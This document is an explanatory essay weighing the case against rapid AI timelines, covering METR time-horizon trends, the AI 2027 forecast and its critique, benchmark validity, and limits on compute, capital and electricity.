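# The case against rapid AI timelines: trends that may end, coding versus research judgement, and benchmarks that overstate ability

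## The rapid forecasts and the three objections to them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters now give very short timelines, expecting AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and progress to speed up sharply once that happens. They expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), defines as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". The term covers a range from a modest form, in which an AI system helps human engineers build a somewhat better system that then helps them somewhat more, to a full form, in which no human researcher takes part. Few people on either side of the dispute deny that the modest form has begun. The two sides disagree over how soon the full form will come and how much faster progress would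 then be.

Critics make three objections. Trends in capability may not continue. Writing code is a different skill from judging which research is worth doing. Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare models, overstate what models can do in real work.

### Two measures of progress

Most of the short timelines rely on a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a collection of software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model finishes nearly all the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and almost none of those that take two days, its 50% horizon is two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human time, not how long the model can run. The model might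 finish a two-hour task in five minutes. Its 80% horizon would be shorter, perhaps half an hour.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), one of the main critics of short timelines, concedes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart was for years among the clearest ways to convey exponential growth in AI, but he objects to what people infer from it.

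The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, so it can compare models over a longer period than any one test allows. The points have no everyday meaning, but Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five more points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If one model scores ten points above another, its horizon should be about four times as long, for example eight hours instead of two.

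### The chain of argument in AI 2027

The most influential worked example of a rapid forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through the years in which its AI systems come to do its research. It has two endings: in one the race continues, and in the other the company slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario and the forecasting models behind it. The reasoning has four linked steps.

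The forecasters treat benchmark results as evidence of ability in real research engineering and extend the trend until it reaches an automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a companion to the scenario, defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The group estimated its arrival in two ways. One method extends METR's time-horizon curve until the tasks are long enough to represent the whole job. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the predicted date when AI systems will have mastered a set of research-engineering problems and adds time for each way in which real work is harder. The forecasters therefore allowed for a difference between test scores and competence, but they had to guess its size, and the forecast depends a good deal on that guess.

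The third link runs from the automated coder to an automated researcher, and the fourth from the researcher to much faster progress. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* gives explicit numbers for these links. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, through better software alone, and then divides that time by the speed-up that AI provides.

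For the step from coder to researcher, the group gave a 15% chance that no gap exists. Otherwise, its central estimate was four years of human-only work, with an 80% interval of one and a half to ten years. It estimated that the automated coder would speed up improvement in the methods for building AI (algorithmic progress) fivefold. If the speedup stayed fivefold, four years of work would take a little under ten months. But the group expected the speedup to reach 25-fold by the time the superhuman AI researcher arrives, and its median for the whole step was about four months, from March 2027 to July 2027.

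The group estimated that the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, would take 19 years of human-only work, or about nine months at 25 times the speed. Its 80% interval for the human-only figure ran from 2.3 to 380 years, which becomes about a month to fifteen years at the faster speed. A scenario can follow only one path through that range, and AI 2027 follows a fast one. Steve Newman notes in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* that by the end of the scenario, AI research is running 2,500 times faster than it would without AI.

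It is possible to accept the first three links and doubt the last. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, insists on separating the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The second claim depends on a loop in which a higher ECI score means more research labour from AI, which increases total research effort, which raises the ECI score again. Davidson asks whether the loop is strong enough to gather speed even with computing power held fixed. Naam estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself.

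### The three objections, weak and strong

The objection about trends applies to the second and fourth links. Its weak form is that no one can assume the trends will continue. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this mistake the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a baby that doubles in weight in its first months but will not keep doubling until it leaves for college. He lists things that could interrupt the trends, including shortages of energy and chips, and limits to training aimed at software tests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that recent gains have come with huge infusions of capital and computing power, which may not continue. The strong form of the objection is that a plateau, a lasting slowdown, is near. That is a prediction, and it needs more evidence than a list of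 things that might go wrong.

Even the weak form has become harder to rely on, because the forecasts no longer need the trend to continue for as long. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, that a straight-line extension of the recent pace, with no further acceleration, would bring an automated researcher by the end of 2027. If the starting point and slope are right, the sceptic needs the trend to break within about thirteen months. The other two objections concern whether they are right.

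The objection about research judgement bears mainly on the third link. Research judgement, which the forecasters usually call research taste, means choosing questions, designing informative experiments, weighing the results and giving up on bad directions. According to the weak version of the objection, automated coding speeds up one part of research, and the remaining parts then limit overall progress. Newman wished that AI 2027 had said more about the specific activities involved in AI research, since without such a list a reader cannot tell which abilities an automated coder would still lack. OpenAI's data on its own coding agents is consistent with this objection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI sorted the agents' activity by phase of research, it found agent use rising across the phases, but high-level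 planning remained rare.

The strong version of the objection is that the methods that produced coding skill will not produce research judgement. Naam expects narrow superintelligence in "highly verifiable" fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a machine can generate endless practice problems and check its own answers. A machine has no comparable way to practise judging whether a research direction will produce useful results two years from now. Marcus makes a similar point about the techniques behind the latest coding models.

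The forecasters largely agree that judgement is the limiting factor, but they disagree about how soon AI systems will have it. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate research taste directly, and in the median run of their filtered model, AI systems had already matched a median human researcher by September 2026. That date deserves some caution because it is inferred without a direct test of taste. It comes from keeping only the runs that reproduce an outside estimate of how fast AI is now speeding up progress.

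The benchmark objection applies to the first link, and an error there affects everything that depends on it. The weak version is that benchmarks overstate ability to some degree, because models do worse on real tasks than on test problems of the same length. Marcus points out that the headline time horizon requires only 50% success and covers only software tasks, which makes it a poor guide to reliability or to work in general. The strong version concerns construct validity, or whether the test measures the ability people think it measures. On this view, growth in the scores is weak evidence of growth in research ability.

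In his September 2026 analysis, Naam compared a benchmark-based 80% horizon of around four hours for one OpenAI model with roughly 15 minutes on research tasks inside OpenAI, a ratio of 16, though he allows that the two sets of tasks are not alike. If the ratio stayed at 16, real work would trail the benchmark by four doublings. At three to four months per doubling, that is a delay of twelve to sixteen months, which a forecaster could allow for. If the ratio is growing, the benchmark overstates the rate of progress as well as the current level, and a date based on it could be wrong by many years. Naam argued in November that the ratio is growing. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published figures in similar detail, while the newest short forecasts rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

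In an exchange on Second Thoughts, Newman observed that by the AI Futures Project's own scoring, uplift (how much more people get done with AI than without it) was at 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that point. The overall figure was higher, at 65%, mainly because of measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters replied that revenue at the leading AI companies had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Higher revenue is fair evidence that the systems are good at more than tests, but weaker evidence that they speed up research.

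### What the objections leave standing

All three objections concern the speed of AI progress, and none implies that machines cannot do research or that advanced AI is impossible. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the critics, builds his account of "responsible AI scepticism" around this distinction. A responsible sceptic, in his description, accepts that capabilities are rising quickly but thinks that self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven, and social change more gradual than the forecasters expect. Such a sceptic does not dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete, confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall, or suppose that human thought has some ingredient that machines could never reproduce.

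Williams thinks none of the reasons for doubt is decisive. Some of his case is about starting assumptions, since predictions of the largest and fastest change in human history should meet a high, though not impossible, standard of evidence. He concludes that sceptics have to allow that the forecasters might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also thinks the forecasters seem to have predicted capabilities better than many of their critics.

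The critics differ in their views. Naam expects AI to advance at a rate that would be astonishing in nearly any other technology, and he says he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. Marcus is further from the forecasters. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, from November 2025, he called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, emphasize the slow spread of new tools through institutions, a stage that comes after the four links. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they warned that readers who accepted their thesis because of that disappointment might not have understood it, since the thesis does not depend on any particular model being weak. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong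 route to human-level intelligence, but his argument leaves open what another method might do.

The AI companies' own statements are less uniform than the scenario. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its November report, however, it still describes humans as central to AI development. Anthropic went further in its share prospectus, where it said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, as Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

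Marcus has described material like AI 2027 as practically marketing for companies that need to raise enormous sums. That suspicion is reasonable for the companies' own statements, although Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged their leaders only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. It fits the AI Futures Project less well, because its members want the companies to pause, or at least to slow down substantially.

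### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. When AI 2027 came out, 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year, but their medians were later. (A single year can be the most likely one even when the later years together are more likely.) At the end of 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation some three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Another update in August shortened the timelines slightly.

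The November update was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and Eli Lifland and colleagues call this the biggest influence on their new dates. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

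| Milestone | Definition | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo's median in April 2026: mid-2028 (AI Futures Project) |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's next goal after a "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction | Target: March 2028 (Help Net Security) |
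| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown (Lifland and colleagues); under 50% for 2027 (Zvi) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |

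The SAR date rests on several calculations. The extension of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty about the inputs. Extending Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI handles gives late 2027. Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, once adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so they are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Lifland and colleagues also say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they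 now infer. That change could be a reason to distrust the model or a measure of how strong the new evidence is.

These dates are hard to compare with other forecasts because people use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean different things. An automated researcher could exist inside one company while most office work went on as before. A system that outperforms experts at every task on a computer might still be unable to repair a boiler, so the same forecaster will give a later date if the definition includes physical work. Under the heading "Time Until What?", Zvi distinguishes between the arrival of a capability, its effects in the physical world, and the point at which human decisions stop mattering. Marcus wrote in 2025 that AGI would probably not come this decade, while AI 2027 cited company chiefs who expected it within five years. These forecasts do not necessarily conflict,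 since they may refer to different things.

The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a missed date would not refute it if governments or companies imposed one. How likely a forecast seems can also depend on how precisely it is stated. An earlier essay, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, had to settle what Anthropic's phrase "powerful AI" would mean in practice before it could assign the prediction a probability of around 6%.

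## Extending past trends into the future

METR builds its trend in two steps. It first estimates each model's 50% horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. It then plots these horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. If the best model's horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, it has doubled three times, or once every four months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the first step does not use release dates, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is a finding rather than a product of the method.

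A forecaster who extends the trend needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 12 hours and the target is a work-year, about 2,000 hours. The target is 167 times as long, or about 7.4 doublings away. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes, and METR has published several estimates of that.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released since 2019. It also suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

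| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time from 12 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 4.2 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.7 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.8 years |

The choice of starting year alone moves the result by well over two years. (METR's January figure for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days, which would take two or three months off the top row.)

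The measured trend also depends on the choice of test tasks. On its old tasks, METR found that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024. On its new tasks, the figures were 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days, for which it published no interval. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set is better but says it probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty.

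A later fit gives almost the same doubling time for the period since 2023. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) refitted METR's data with models released up to April 2026 in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will start building software they now buy. They estimated a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154. At that pace, models would reach a 50% horizon of one work-month (167 hours) around September 2027, or in November 2028 on the slower trend since 2019. At 80% success, they would reach a work-month between September 2028 and August 2030, and a work-year between January 2030 and August 2032. Forecasters who accept the same measurements can therefore reach dates years apart if they require different levels of reliability.

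It can be reasonable to extend a trend from either a long or a short period of past data. A long period makes it harder to mistake a burst for a trend, but a short one makes sense if companies have changed how they build models. They did so around 2024, when they began to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts the faster pace of tenfold a year, which is a doubling about every 110 days, but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is that a company can quickly increase the computing it uses for reinforcement learning while that is a small share of its computing budget, but once the share is large, further growth requires a larger budget.

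### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Many processes that begin exponentially end up as an S-curve, in which growth slows and then levels off. The standard formula for one is the logistic curve. If E is the value an exponential would have reached and C is the ceiling, then

logistic value = E / (1 + E/C)

While the exponential curve is far below the logistic curve's ceiling, the two curves are nearly the same. Suppose the ceiling on the time horizon is 100 hours. When the exponential reaches 10 hours, the logistic curve is at 10 / (1 + 10/100), or about 9.1 hours, which is 9% lower. Measurements of the time horizon are much too coarse to show a difference that small. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

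A plateau would also be hard to detect from the slope. On a logistic curve with a 100-hour ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used up, so a doubling time that began at 131 days would have lengthened to 144 days at 9.1 hours, well within METR's interval. About fourteen months later, the exponential would be at 100 hours and the logistic curve at 50. After one more doubling time, they would be at 200 and 67. A plateau could therefore go from undetectable to obvious in less than two years, and a forecast made at the beginning of that period would have looked well supported.

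METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings, so that 100 hours and 100,000 hours would both fit. This uncertainty is a good reason to put wide margins on any extrapolation, but not to expect a plateau, because predictions of a plateau are subject to it too. METR also says that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown in the growth of the time horizon.

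The data do rule out linear growth, in which the horizon lengthens by the same number of minutes each month. METR found that a linear trend fits badly, and *Think Fast* (2026) reports the same for a related measure, which covers tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. In that study, an exponential accounted for 87% of the variation in the horizons and a linear trend for only 46%. A hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity on a definite date, came close to the exponential at 82%, but that date moved a great deal when the researchers resampled the data. A logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit about as well as the exponential, so the curves that fit tolerably include one that keeps growing exponentially, one that reaches infinity on a definite date and one that levels off.

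A forecaster who extends the line in hours also assumes that each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the relation between human time and difficulty curve to fit the results. Tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation was close to the straight line METR assumes.

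The progress still shows up in the reanalysis. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability directly, without converting it to hours, the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's original ones. The meaning of the hours becomes less certain further up the scale, because METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours and nobody has shown that longer ones would continue the pattern. A modest gain in ability could lengthen the horizon sharply if month-long projects are hardly more difficult for an AI system than week-long ones. If they require something new, such as noticing in the third week that the original plan was wrong, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising.

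### The critique of AI 2027's timeline model

An argument over AI 2027 centred on that uncertainty about long tasks. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, examines the roughly 300 lines of code behind the scenario's timelines forecast. The code simulates the arrival date of the superhuman coder many times, drawing inputs from ranges that the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, chose.

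In the simpler of their two methods, the forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. Each gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Their total never exceeds 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

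The date when the curve reaches infinity does not depend on where the curve begins. titotal cites a Reddit user who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Since the most likely date hardly changed when the starting horizon shrank by a factor of sixty billion, it depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal accepts that an equation can eventually break down and still be a fair approximation for a few years, but wanted strong reasons for choosing this one and found the forecasters' reasons weak.

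The forecasters' most substantial reason was that, for people, two-month tasks are not much harder than one-month tasks, whereas two-day tasks are noticeably harder than one-day tasks. titotal doubted this, particularly for language models, which can learn short jobs from countless tutorials but have far fewer examples of year-long ones. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the forecasters assumed that difficulty levels off as tasks get longer. Within the measured range, difficulty is flat only for tasks of two to thirty minutes, and for longer tasks it rises at about the rate METR assumes. The forecasters could still be right about month-long tasks, but the existing measurements don't support their assumption.

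The code also added a separate speed-up for AI's help with research and applied it to every curve, including the one labelled exponential. titotal ran the formula backwards and found it implied that progress in 2025 should have been 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, one of the model's own authors, had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

The forecasters replied that they preferred their other method, benchmarks and gaps, in which the shape of the curve matters less, but titotal thought that method was worse. Its write-up presents a logistic curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, to estimate when AI systems will match the best human. The forecasters had set the curve's ceiling by hand, well above human level. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve showed AI systems already almost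 at their maximum, a result titotal did not believe either. The simulation, however, never used the curve. It used date ranges that the forecasters entered directly. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the fitted curve had "informed" these estimates.

To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points. The curves fit equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, and got dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

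Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted parts of it. By titotal's account, Lifland agreed to correct the description of the RE-Bench step and to drop one argument for the faster curve, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. He also accepted that a widely shared graph, which Scott Alexander had called AI 2027's prediction, did not represent the model's output. In June 2025 the group released a revised model that treated the 10% as uncertain and made Lifland's dates about two years later, with a median of 2030 under his preferred method. It also raised the probability that growth would eventually become faster than exponential to about 90%, with the change starting later in many runs. titotal found no more justification for the delayed version than for the original.

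The critique is convincing about the precision of the forecast. It is weaker as a case for long timelines, which titotal did not offer it as, because five of the six curves reach the superhuman coder within about ten years. Much of the spread comes from disagreement over the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic set the 80% horizon at six weeks and Lifland set it at ten years, a gap of more than six doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that gap amounts to more than two years, on top of any disagreement about which curve to use.

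Results since then allow a rough test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The longest in METR's data, as Malo and colleagues report it, is 3.1 hours, for a model released in April 2026. That is about 3.6 doublings in fourteen months. The same rise would have taken 25 months at seven months per doubling, 16 months at the forecasters' four and a half, and 14 months if they also assumed each doubling was 10% shorter than the last.

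The forecasters did better on the pace of growth than their critic, who had objected to their use of the recent doubling time instead of the long-run one. But their full model, which added the speed-up from AI research, did badly. In titotal's reconstruction, its median faster-than-exponential curve reached Jurkovic's six weeks in the middle of 2026, about eighty times the longest horizon METR had measured. The two curves central to the argument differ by only two months over the whole period, which is far too little to tell them apart with two models and a change of test problems in between.

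### How earlier predictions turned out

Predictions of a plateau have been less accurate than predictions that extended past trends. In March 2022, Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". His main complaints were about truthfulness and reasoning, which a time horizon for software tasks does not directly measure. But anyone who read the title as a forecast that capabilities would stall was wrong, as GPT-4 came out a year later.

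The next wave of doubt had stronger evidence. In November 2024, Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from making models larger. METR's figures fit that account. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, had one of five or six, which is less than one doubling. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached two hours that April. Progress from making models larger had slowed, but training them to reason and act through reinforcement learning had taken over. A sceptic could have been right about the slowdown and still have made a bad forecast.

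The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 is harder to classify, because the result depends on which set of METR's tasks is used. On the tasks METR was using at the time, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 for GPT-5 in just under four months, a doubling time of almost seven months, matching the old trend. On the revised tasks, it rose from 121 minutes to 214, a doubling time of about four and a half months, which is close to the faster trend since 2023. GPT-5 fell short of people's hopes, but neither set of figures shows a plateau.

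Malo and colleagues checked this more systematically by fitting a trend to only the leading models released in 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with later ones. All eight later models had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted, and the median one was 3.6 times as long. At their doubling time of 129 days, growth by a factor of 3.6 takes about eight months, so someone who extended the trend at the end of 2024 would typically have predicted these horizons about eight months too late.

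The eight results are closer to one observation, that growth sped up around the turn of 2025, than to eight separate successes. Each leading model builds on earlier ones, so once the field had moved above the line, the next model was likely to be above it too. Malo and colleagues warn that their choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may also have affected the results. The results are still strong evidence against predictions of a slowdown in that period. They also show that a simple extrapolation can be wrong by a factor of three or four within about a year and a half, and the next error may not be in the same direction.

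Some well-informed people were also too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that software forecasts for 2026 made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. At the time of those forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured, about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR estimated 17.4 hours for the April 2026 model, nearly the figure implied for year-end, although that estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable. Benjamin Todd reviewed recent forecasts and likewise concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress.

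The boldest forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario and found that, overall, events had moved at 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the superhuman coder due in March 2027 would arrive about a year later. The scenario was most accurate on the quantities that are easiest to extrapolate, such as benchmark scores, and least accurate on uplift, which matters most for a feedback loop in research.

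### From past accuracy to the next few years

A forecaster who has been right about a trend deserves more trust on the same trend over a similar period. This strengthens the case for rapid progress through 2027, which needs only about another year of growth at the recent pace. A good track record supports forecasts for the early 2030s much less. Going from a time horizon of 12 hours to one of a work-year takes 7.4 doublings, nearly as many as the eight between GPT-4's four minutes and the longest horizon METR has published. Most of those 7.4 doublings lie beyond the longest tasks anyone has used to measure time horizons.

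Predicting the trend correctly also doesn't show that someone can predict recursive self-improvement. Human researchers did most of the work behind the growth that METR measured, with some help from AI toward the end. Someone can extrapolate that growth correctly for years and learn little about how fast progress would be if AI systems did the research. The faster-than-exponential part of AI 2027's model was an attempt to estimate that speed, and it is the part of the model with the least data behind it.

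The failed predictions of a plateau are also limited evidence. Anyone who keeps predicting the end of an exponential trend will be wrong until it ends, so we would see a run of failures even if a ceiling were close. The failures do show that the usual signs of trouble (a disappointing release, a quiet year, reports of diminishing returns) have been poor guides to what came next. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) make a related point about studies of what AI cannot do. A limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and since 2019 later models have passed such limits within months. They add that the trend could still stop.

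If growth in the length of tasks AI can complete slowed or sped up in the summer of 2026, METR's public chart of this trend, the best known in AI forecasting, might not show it. METR last added a model to the chart on 8 May 2026, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers newer systems, including twelve released in September 2026, but Malo and colleagues note that it does not measure task length and that the leading models' scores are too close to rank with confidence.

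## Whether compute, money and data can keep growing

A fitted trend cannot show when growth in AI capabilities will stop, but the causes of that growth might. AI companies have made progress by using more computing power (compute), money, electricity, text and researchers, and they have multiplied most of these year after year. These inputs are finite, so they cannot keep multiplying for long. If their growth slows and nothing replaces them, progress in capabilities should slow too. This argument for a plateau is stronger than the general point that exponential growth ends, because it rests on quantities that anyone can check.

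The table shows what would happen if recent rates continued for five more years. Most of the rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The rates for electricity and capital spending come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the rate for staff comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

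| Input | Growth in a year | Growth in five years at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times | 3,100 times | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 530 times | Epoch AI |
| Electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres | 3 times | 240 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 98 times | Epoch AI |
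| Capital spending of the big cloud companies | 1.7 times | 14 times | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6 times | 10 times | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | 7 times | Epoch AI |

If OpenAI's data centres kept tripling in power each year, they would go from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030. All the AI in the world now draws only tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

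### Where each input runs short

Training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Companies can make up the difference for a while by training for longer, and longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a company does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods.

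Companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80% after five years. After that they could grow no faster than the chip industry.

At that point, fourfold annual growth for the leading companies would require close to fourfold annual growth in the whole industry's output. Chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. At the required rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun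 to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

The next few increases in compute look easier to pay for, though more of the money will have to be borrowed. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines one case of such borrowing. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease and another $15.2 billion for data centres to house them, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and pays 8.5% interest, against 5.75% for the largest protected portion.

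Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for tens of billions of dollars, but most of the debt relied on guarantees from richer companies, and it is weak evidence that anyone could raise trillions. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

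A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and spending more cannot easily shorten that. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger projects take longer to finish, and that investors unsure of their returns will build in stages and wait to see what each stage earns. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s (the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit), and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody opens a larger site before then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

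Growth in chip supply has already slowed once. The computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion of capital spending.

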